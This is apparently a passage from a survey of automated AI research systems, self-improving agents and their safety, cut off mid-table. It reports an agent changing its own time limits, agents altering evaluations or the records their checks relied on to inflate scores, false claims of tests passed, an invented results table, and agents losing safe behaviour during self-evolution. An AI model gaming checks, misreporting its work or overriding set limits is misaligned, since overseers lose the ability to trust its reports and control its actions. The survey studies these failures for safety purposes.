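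Lu and colleagues list many other faults. The system sometimes implemented an idea wrongly in ways that were hard to spot. A few of its language-modelling ideas appeared to work only because they leaked later text into the predictions. One early version invented a whole table of results after its instructions told it always to include that kind of experiment. The researchers advise readers to treat the papers as hints to follow up and not to take them at face value. In some early runs, the system also edited its own code to extend the time limits the researchers had set, and they advised running it in an isolated container with restricted internet access and a cap on storage.

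### What an independent test found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tried the 2024 version on a topic they chose, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. They had to write the goal, a complete experimental program and two seed ideas, though they had expected to give the system a prompt and leave it to work. The system added ten more ideas.

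The system labelled all twelve ideas novel. Several were established techniques, and Semantic Scholar listed papers on one of the seed ideas, e-fold cross-validation, under exactly that name. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. In one paper, the system claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had gone up.

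The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers, which seems fair, but it missed their most serious faults. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers written by people. It rejected nine, including some that human reviewers had accepted, and accepted one that human reviewers had rejected.

They still found the system remarkable for its price. Each paper cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work, mostly by an undergraduate. They compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline. The test was small, with one dataset and one template, and it used GPT-4o, which had done worse than Claude in Sakana's own tests. Current models would make fewer of these mistakes.

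They also observed that the "novel" label decided whether an idea went ahead, but that the program made no further use of the scores for interestingness and feasibility. The interestingness score is the feature of The AI Scientist that looks most like curiosity, and it appears to have had no effect on what the program did. The prompt does ask for interesting ideas, though, which may well have influenced what the model proposed.

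### Tree search without a template

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a template. People give the system a broad topic, and it searches the literature as it drafts proposals that resemble paper abstracts. It then writes the code from scratch.

A tree also replaced the fixed sequence of experiments. Each node in the tree is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. The program runs the code, and a model that can read images inspects the plots. If the code crashes or the plots are misleading, the program marks the node as buggy. It then picks several nodes to extend at the same time. Some are buggy nodes that need repair, and the rest are the ones a language model considers most promising based on their results and plots.

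The search has four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the best node, and the next stage starts from that node alone.

Yamada and colleagues cite MAP-Elites as one inspiration, but their tree search has only a limited resemblance to it. MAP-Elites keeps the best design of every kind, while the tree search keeps many versions within a stage and then discards all but one. That makes sense for finishing a paper with limited resources, but it throws away versions that could have been stepping stones to later discoveries.

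### The paper that passed a first round of review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes both versions and reports a test with human reviewers. The team submitted three papers written by the tree-search version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", is for negative and unexpected results. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

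One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it after the first round of review, as agreed in advance. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. One success in three is below the workshop's acceptance rate, though three papers are too few to establish a success rate. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

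The successful paper tested whether penalizing large changes between successive steps in a network's internal representation would help the network handle unfamiliar arithmetic expressions. The paper reported plainly that the penalty didn't help. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test data may have overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. Neither of the two reviews they had permission to publish mentions the overlap.

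People did a lot of selecting before the reviewers saw any papers. The team gave the system the workshop's theme, and it produced about 20 ideas. They then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications and got about 20 more. They picked three of these roughly 40 ideas, ran each one several times, and submitted the best paper from each.

Yamada and colleagues compare this filtering to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit, and point out that nobody edited the ideas, code or text. The *Nature* paper adds that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, but among many others and at greater total cost. Both points are correct, and they support the claim that an AI system wrote a paper good enough for a workshop, but they don't show that the system could have picked out that paper itself. Choosing among 40 plausible ideas takes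 a kind of judgement that language models have had trouble imitating, and here people supplied it.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found four recurring faults in automated scientists: they choose unsuitable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misuse performance measures, and pick out favourable results after the fact. A finished paper can hide all four. They conclude that the field needs auditing as well as better evaluation, and a paper that got past its reviewers despite a possible 57% overlap is a good argument for that.

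### How far to trust the automated reviewer

Three submissions are too few to show whether the system is improving, so Lu's team uses its automated reviewer to measure that. In the 2026 version, a language model writes five independent reviews of each paper, and another call to a model weighs them and decides whether to accept the paper, as an area chair does at a conference.

The team tested this reviewer on ICLR papers that had already been accepted or rejected. One set of 1,000 came from 2017 to 2024, so the model's training data may have included the decisions. The other came from 2025, after the training data ended. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two separate committees judged the same submissions.

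| | Human committees | AI, 2017–2024 papers | AI, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejects a paper that deserved acceptance | 52% | 17% | 17% |
| Accepts a paper that deserved rejection | 17% | 45% | 52% |

"Deserved" here means only what the conference, or the other committee, decided. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. For the 2025 papers these are 83% and 48%, which average about 66%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the reviewer performs about as well as people do, but acknowledge that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

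Although the averages are equal, human committees reject half the good papers, while the automated reviewer accepts half the bad ones. Accepting so many bad papers is a serious weakness in a filter for machine-written papers, which are cheap to produce and mostly mediocre. Suppose 10 papers in a batch of 100 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of them, along with 47 of the other 90. A human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones.

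A lenient reviewer can still tell better papers from worse ones, so the trends the team found with it may be real. Papers scored higher when newer language models wrote them and when the tree search could run more experiments. By this measure, papers from recent models came close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

### The Agentic Scientist and its human steering

Sakana's latest version depends more openly on people. In *The Agentic Scientist* (October 2026), Lange, Grillotti and colleagues argue that fully autonomous research agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and tend to make short-sighted improvements. They designed the new system to work either alone or as a researcher's tool.

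A run begins with a task specification that includes a starting program and another program that scores attempted improvements. Researchers can write the specification or have an agent draft it from a short brief. Several workers then investigate in parallel. In each cycle, one agent proposes a falsifiable hypothesis and a checklist (a "rubric") of what would count as a proper test. That agent isn't allowed to run anything, so a second agent does the experiment. The workers share their conclusions, including failures. Further agents run control experiments on the winning program and write the paper, linking each claim to the data behind it. An auditing agent checks for exaggeration.

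Lange's team used a development version to study error diffusion, an old method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way of passing errors back through a network. The resulting paper won a place as a talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference, after one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. Lange and colleagues are clear that the researchers produced it with the system's help. The work divided roughly as follows:

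- People chose the research direction, the baseline, the benchmarks and the first rubrics. They also moved the project from image recognition to reinforcement learning halfway through.
- The system proposed and tested the methods. It worked out how to extend error diffusion from two categories to many, and reached 96.7% accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits.
- People checked the code, results and references. They removed citations that didn't support the text, added statistical tests, and changed a claim that the method "significantly exceeds" its rival to say that the two perform about equally.

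Before submission, the researchers inserted text equal to 17.5% of the length of the system's draft and deleted 10.7%. After the reviews, they inserted a further 32.8% and deleted 15.6%, measured against the submitted version. Lange and colleagues call the edits limited, which is fair compared with the editing anyone's first draft needs. But word counts understate how much the researchers steered the work, since choosing the topic and ruling out invalid methods take very few words.

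The system did more on its own in later studies. One began with an existing method for loading documents into a language model's weights, which made mistakes when a long text contained several facts. The system traced the mistakes to how the method combined its pieces. Its attempted fixes that ignored the user's question reached at most 51.7% accuracy on an artificial test. Choosing which piece to use based on the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and two smaller changes to how the method prepared and divided the text raised it to 98.0%. In another study, the system designed an optimisation algorithm that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven robot-control tasks that had not been used during the search. Lange's team has since added this algorithm to a public software library.

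The new checks still miss violations of requirements that nobody thought to write down. One task asked for a better training procedure but never said that the evaluation had to stay the same. In two of three runs with one setup, the agent also changed the evaluation so that the model answered by majority vote, which raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubrics detected the change, and the researchers found it only by checking by hand.

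### Where research agents stop improving

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, described a more general limit in a 2026 talk that Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) summarises. On an open problem, the best agents improve quickly at first and then level off, while human experts keep improving with more time. The agents are good at varying and combining known methods but weak at pursuing unfamiliar directions and making the conceptual leaps that change a field.

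Raileanu attributes this to the lack of a good reward. AlphaGo could find a move that no human would have played because winning at Go is easy to define, whereas much of the work in open research is deciding what counts as progress. One of her proposals is to score ideas for novelty and variety as well as performance, with a language model judging how interesting they are as a stopgap. Another is to train agents on huge numbers of research tasks so that they get better at discovery in general. Her team has built a generator, DiscoBench, that can produce more than 400 million such tasks, and early results suggest that more varied training helps agents on unseen problems.

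Air Street Press gives no measurements of the plateau, and agents have been improving so fast that it will have moved. But some of Sakana's results fit the account. When the Agentic Scientist worked on fine-tuning a language model for mathematics, it raised test accuracy from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, and Lange and colleagues say the gains came from combining known techniques. Four parallel workers did no better than two, perhaps because they pursued similar small improvements. The document-loading study is evidence against the account, since the system traced the problem to a different cause instead of just adjusting the settings, though people had still supplied the problem and the score.

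Lila Sciences, an American start-up that runs automated laboratories, is making a major effort to remove this limit. In 2025 it hired Kenneth Stanley, the co-inventor of novelty search, to build an open-endedness team. According to the company's *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the team now has nine people, including Joel Lehman, Stanley's co-author on novelty search. They develop quality-diversity algorithms and combine them with language models, for instance by recording what a model has already suggested and asking it for something different. The company's projects include searches for new mRNA treatments and for quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics.

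Lila's connection to real laboratories matters because every other system in this section experiments only on computers. Physical experiments are slow and expensive, but they can produce results that nobody involved expected. Thomas Sheppard, a member of the team, recalls an internship at a synthetic diamond company where samples the staff had thrown out as poor turned out to be the ones they needed. So far, the evidence for Lila's approach is mostly stories like this one. The profile comes from the company itself and reports no experimental results. In September 2026, Lila promised a batch of papers for the autumn, along with a white paper covering idea generation, judging interest and the full cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Lila also says that people will still set priorities and allocate resources.

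### Who chooses the questions

The systems differ in how much of the work people do, but people chose the field in every case. The table includes AutoDiscovery, which searches datasets for results that change a language model's beliefs, because its reward comes closest to curiosity.

| System | Who chose the field? | Who chose the question? | What did it reward or select for? | Does the design value knowledge for its own sake? |
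|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, with templates | People, by writing the template | A language model, after one or two human examples | Ideas without a close match in the literature | No. The self-rated interest had no apparent effect |
| The AI Scientist, tree search | People, by giving a theme | A language model proposed about 40 ideas and people picked three | Good results and clear plots, then people's choice of the best paper | No |
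| The Agentic Scientist, error diffusion | People | People set the aim, and the system chose hypotheses within it | A higher score that also satisfied the rubrics | No |
| The Agentic Scientist, working alone | People | People set the task, and the system chose how to tackle it | A higher score | No |
| Lila's open-endedness team | The company | People set priorities, and algorithms suggest what to try | Variety as well as quality | Nothing published suggests it |
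| AutoDiscovery | People, by supplying a dataset | A language model | Changes in the model's beliefs | Partly. The search rewards surprise, but nothing trains the model to want it |

"Reward" is a loose term for most of these systems. The Sakana systems train only the small networks in their experiments. Otherwise, they prompt an already trained language model and keep the outputs that do best on some test. According to Lu and colleagues, the prompt for the template version casts the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who hopes to publish something important, so the human motive it describes is ambition rather than curiosity.

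Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose a stricter use of the word. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity rewards in 1991, is one of the authors. They would call an agent built on a language model curious only if it meets four conditions:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. What it observes improves those predictions while it works.
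3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations have dropped out of the text the model can see.

An agent that also decides what to investigate would count as curious in the open-ended sense. Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents studying a new material. One thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. The other keeps several rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish between them. Only the second is curious by their definition, although both try many things and may keep records. They argue that current language-model agents mostly resemble the first.

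The Agentic Scientist seems to meet these conditions only in part. It has to state a falsifiable hypothesis before each experiment, and its workers pass on their conclusions. It falls short on the third because it adopts a new program only when the score goes up, even if it could have learned a lot from a lower-scoring one. The tree-search version also extends the experiments that look most successful, which aren't necessarily the most informative. AutoDiscovery does better on this condition because its search returns to areas that have produced surprises, but the original version didn't use its earlier findings when forming later expectations.

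One could object that this standard is too strict about how a system works internally. A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, but it can still use earlier results to make better predictions, which people would normally call learning. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether this kind of learning could satisfy some of their conditions. For systems whose relevant workings are hidden inside a network, they say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent.

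An agent could meet all the conditions without having knowledge as a final goal. An oil company drills test wells where it expects to learn the most, but it does so to find oil. Likewise, an automated scientist could always choose the most informative experiment because its designers had asked for a better battery. The definition concerns how an agent investigates, which could be exactly the same whether the agent wants knowledge for its own sake or as a means to something else.

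Developers also differ in how much they hand over. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that stops after every round of research, proposes several directions, and waits for a scientist to choose or revise one. Lange and colleagues would still have a person write the research brief, but they want to automate the drafting of tasks, which they describe as the last manual step between the brief and a finished run.

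## Open-ended search applied to AI systems themselves

The automated scientists described so far mostly improve programs and small models that people chose for them. The same kind of search can also be applied to the system that runs it. If an AI system edits its own code and becomes better at editing code, its next edit may be better still. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and some of the people who developed novelty search, POET and OMNI now pursue it.

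### AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, set out the idea before language models could write much useful code. Most AI researchers, Clune argued, follow a manual path. They look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually put them together. Clune's partial list runs to dozens of blocks, whereas the notable attempts to combine them had used roughly six to thirteen. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, which starts simple and learns as much as possible for itself. It has three parts:

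1. **Learned architectures.** A search program designs the structure of the neural network, which engineers normally do by hand.
2. **Learned learning algorithms.** The system works out how the network should change with experience, so it doesn't depend on a rule that people wrote.
3. **Generated environments.** The system makes the worlds and tasks it learns from. Clune considered this the hardest part and the least studied, and had just helped to build POET as a first step.

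Clune's first argument comes from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, people first tried to program the whole system, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let the program learn everything, which worked better. Clune expected that AI systems would likewise come to learn their own learning methods, and that these would work better than hand-designed ones.

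The second argument is that the approach has already worked once. Darwinian evolution is a simple process with no understanding, and it produced the human mind. This shows that an intelligence-generating algorithm is possible, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run one. Clune concedes that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation. A single success is also weak evidence about the odds, because people can only ask about them on a planet where evolution succeeded.

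Clune thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. The systems that followed take a large shortcut by starting from language models that have already learned from human writing and searching only for better ways to use them.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, with Clune as a senior author, built a coding agent that edits its own code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most real changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests them instead:

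1. The archive starts with one agent. It consists of a language model and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive.
3. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
5. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks, and the most promising children get the longest tests.
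6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The program then returns to step 2.

The choice of parent in step 2 favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a proportion α of its tasks and has n working children, its weight is

> w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − ½))) × 1/(1 + n)

Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Here is an invented archive of three agents.

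| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the best score, but the program has already tried four changes to it, so it is more likely to pick B next. Even C has some chance of being picked, for the same reason that MAP-Elites keeps slow designs.

### What it gained, and at what cost

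The main run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model and produced 80 children. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from Python projects, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0%. The team also ran the system on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
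|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive is a weak baseline, because one bad edit leaves it stuck with a bad agent. A fairer comparison is a version that always edits the best agent, which the full system beat by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The full system did better because it can also build on lower-scoring agents. Twice in the winning agent's ancestry, a child scored below its parent but still led to a better agent.

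These comparisons held the number of children constant, but not the cost. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-editing cost about $10,000 each. The team repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the SWE-bench figure comes from one run. The search also selected the best agent using some of the tasks in the table. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

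The successful edits were ones a good engineer might try. The agent learned to view part of a file and replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file. It also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the gain with either of two Claude models was only a little over one point, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the improvements are general.

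The language model never changed. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code, but they didn't attempt it. They also didn't let the agent modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents. They showed that a fixed model can build better tools for itself, and they acknowledge that stronger models may need such tools less on these benchmarks.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

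The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that agents get better at editing themselves as they get better at their tasks. This is true of coding, because agents edit themselves by changing their own code, but of few other subjects. An agent that got better at poetry, for example, wouldn't get better at editing itself. People also wrote the step that selects what each parent agent should improve, and the system can't change that step.

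*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part does the task and another edits the program, including the editing part itself. The table gives median scores over five runs on two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot.

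| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed editing part | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. The paper describes both self-editing and the archive as necessary, but the confidence interval for the version without an archive runs up to 0.56 on papers, so that version seems to have worked in some runs. Hyperagents also didn't significantly outperform the version that people had adapted by hand, though matching it without manual adaptation is still a real achievement.

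More strikingly, the skill of improving carried over to a new subject. The team took editing parts that had evolved on papers and robots and used them to produce graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original editing part typically made no progress, while the evolved ones produced much better graders, using methods such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance. *Hyperagents* doesn't claim that improvement accelerated or would continue without limit, since the language models, tasks and tests all stayed fixed.

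Other successors change how the search chooses parents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how productive all its descendants are. A real program can only estimate this measure, but *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem behind the approach: under certain assumptions, a program that knew the measure's true value could imitate Schmidhuber's original machine.

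### An agent that passed its check without doing the work

The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers also tried to use it to fix a fault. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lot of text to read, it sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, though it had run none. The team scored agents on how well they avoided these false reports and ran the system for 150 rounds.

One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage. The automatic check relied on records that the agent's own code produced, and this agent had changed the code so that the check had nothing to detect, despite instructions to leave those records alone. This did not solve the problem of false reports.

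The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, which made this kind of cheating less common but didn't prevent it. The case doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone, because a search that keeps high-scoring agents will also keep one whose score comes from a misguided edit. Either way, anyone who looked only at the scores would have picked the wrong agent.

The developers found no harmful behaviour in the main coding runs. They kept the agents in isolated environments with time limits and reviewed the changes. They say they are confident the work was never unsafe, but they also say scaled-up versions could be.

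### Losing safe behaviour along the way

A system can also lose good behaviour that its score doesn't measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution and looks for it in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow).

They also tested Absolute Zero, the system that trains a language model on its own puzzles, and every version they tested became less safe after training. When they repeated the training and measured safety every 10 steps, it drifted downwards, although the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. The next table shows two other cases, in which agents practised on ordinary programming tasks and then received requests for harmful code. The simple remedy was to add an instruction, such as to treat memories as references rather than rules.

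| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new, harmless-looking workflow generated three answers and selected one. It tended to select the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was harmful.

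The results for tools are harder to interpret because there is no figure from before the agents evolved to compare them with. On average, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. *SEABench* (2026) criticizes the whole study for comparing evolved agents with unevolved ones without tracing particular failures to particular changes. For instance, the memory agent might have refused less often after reading any long list of coding tips.

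The criticism is less fair to one experiment with a simulated customer-service agent. The agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to earn good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, and Shao and colleagues could identify the refund episode in the logs as the cause.

### When the archive keeps an unsafe program in use

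Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, tested what happens after a failure is discovered. They had language models make small programs more efficient without breaking rules about who may do what. Each starting program was correct and checked permission before every protected action.

A program can save money by storing the result of a permission check and repeating the check only when the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the original tests. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw permission without changing the token. Under this rule, the cheaper programs carried out forbidden actions, while the starting programs remained correct.

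The researchers next examined which program the system would run. They followed 48 histories, using archive components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve. Some branches kept the scores programs had earned under the old rule, and others retested the archived programs. The table shows how many histories ended with an unsafe program after 60 edits.

| Scores used to choose programs | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events |
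|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |

In all 22 cases, the archive already contained a correct program, but the old scores ranked an unsafe one higher. The same programs were still in use after 100 edits.

In a separate set of 72 histories, the researchers varied whether a program had to pass the new tests before the system edited it and before the system ran it. Checking only the programs chosen for editing left 22 unsafe programs running, while checking the programs chosen to run left none that the updated tests could detect.

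A system that tests its programs also needs a plan for when they fail. Some systems keep the current program whenever every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. In each of 14 such cases, this rule left the unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety. Editing the original program also worked better than editing the failed one. Of the same 42 failures, 14 were still unsafe after six generations of editing the failed program, compared with one after editing the original.

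Much of this follows from the set-up, since a score from last month can't reflect a rule that people introduced today. The experiment is still useful because it shows that finding a fault, having a repair and using the repair are separate steps. It also shows that safety needn't cancel the benefits, since with full testing the programs in the main study ended up correct and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests. But the researchers wrote the new rule and supplied tests for it. A company that didn't notice its circumstances had changed would have no reason to refresh its scores.

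### What open-ended search adds to the risk

Most of these failures could occur in any self-improving system. A search that always edited the best agent would also reward an agent that had disabled its check. The safety losses in Absolute Zero and the refund agent didn't depend on an archive of varied designs. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists general dangers such as drift away from the intended goals, erosion of safety properties and distorted selection, which can all build up over a single line of updates. It cautions that studies of one round of training don't by themselves establish drift over many rounds.

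An open-ended archive adds two problems. First, it keeps agents that a narrower search would discard. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits any child that can still edit code, without testing its safety, and a flawed agent may become a parent long after it first appeared. Second, scores go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, a simple line of descent that tested each new version repaired the unsafe programs promptly, while an archive with old scores kept them.

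But the archive also makes recovery easier, because it keeps earlier versions to fall back on and a record of which edit led to which agent. The evidence therefore favours managing the archive well over abandoning it. Neither this study nor the Darwin Gödel Machine study compares how often open-ended and ordinary search create new safety flaws, so the greater variety from open-ended search could bring more of them.

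None of these failures required curiosity. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewards agents for higher test scores, not for learning about the world. Giving a system control over more of itself is a separate source of risk. *Hyperagents* argues that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to edit its own evaluation, though its main experiments kept the evaluation fixed. An agent that could edit its evaluation could cheat more easily than the one that interfered with its records.

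### Who is building self-improving AI

Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence (Recursive), the company closest to his proposal. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, leads it, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind, is another co-founder (The Next Web, 2026). Recursive launched publicly in May 2026 with $650 million. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls self-improvement through open-ended algorithms the fastest path to superintelligence.

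Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. The system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. All three benchmarks supply a clear target, so the results show that the system can optimise, but not that it can decide what is worth pursuing.

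The company's statements about safety are still general. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a plan for guardrails against risky output, and Amazon's *Recursive signs 410 million multi year collaboration with AWS* describes AI that experiments on how to improve itself safely. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, promises to prioritise safety and expand safety work as the technology grows more powerful. The most concrete point is that open-ended search methods such as Rainbow Teaming, which generates many different prompts that might make a model misbehave, can find weaknesses for developers to fix. This is useful, but Clune's essay names no test that a new system must pass and no result that would make the company stop.

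Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, has set up a laboratory in Tokyo for recursive self-improvement. In its announcement, the company describes self-edits that pass benchmarks but then fail in use, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints. It calls such failures the central engineering problem. The company promises to publish openly, and it wants self-improvement to work with modest computing power so that countries without giant data centres can take part. Openness would help outsiders check the work, but well-documented methods that need little computing power would also let more groups run such systems without adequate safeguards.

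The largest laboratories are approaching self-improvement through their everyday research, without a special commitment to open-ended search. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern".

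It is hard to say how much this speeds up progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

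In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI laboratories, itself included, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the company for pressing ahead despite its own warning. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes, and analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A coordinated slowdown would have to overcome this problem, since a laboratory that waits alone can't stop its rivals from going first.

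## What an agent that wants knowledge for its own sake would value

None of the systems described so far clearly has knowledge as its final goal, but theorists have worked out how an agent with only that goal would behave. Although nobody can build this knowledge-seeking agent exactly, its definition is precise enough to show what would and would not affect its decisions.

### An agent whose only goal is information

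The definition grew out of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs somebody to supply that reward. Orseau, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent that does not need one, because its goal is to explore its world as well as possible. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a guide to this family of agents, notes that this agent learns and plans as AIXI does and differs only in what it tries to maximise.

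Orseau's first version assumed a world without chance. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, extended the idea to worlds with random events. Their agent maximises expected information gain, the amount by which it expects to reduce its uncertainty about which world it is in. For a single action a, this is

> IG(a) = Σ P(W) · P(e | W, a) · log₂ [P(e | W, a) / P(e | a)]

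The sum covers every possible world W and every observation e that could follow action a. P(W) is the agent's current belief in world W, P(e | W, a) is the chance of e in that world, and P(e | a) is the agent's forecast of e, averaged over all the worlds. If an observation is equally likely in every world, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the agent learns nothing from seeing it.

Leike and Hutter (2015) give the full definition in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. It applies the same idea to everything the agent would observe over its lifetime. They also show that a computer program can produce a series of answers that eventually settles on near-optimal behaviour, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

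Suppose an agent knows that one of eight minerals lies under a town, all equally likely, and it has time for one action. It could watch ten pixels of random static. It could drill a hole that shows whether the mineral is one of the four heavy ones, or lower a magnet that responds only to iron ore, one of the heavy four. Or it could blow up the town and examine the rubble, which would identify the mineral. The last two columns show how other kinds of agent would score the same actions.

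| Action | Expected information gain | Uncertainty about what it will see | Value to an agent that wants iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch static | 0 bits | 10 bits | 0 |
| Drill | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
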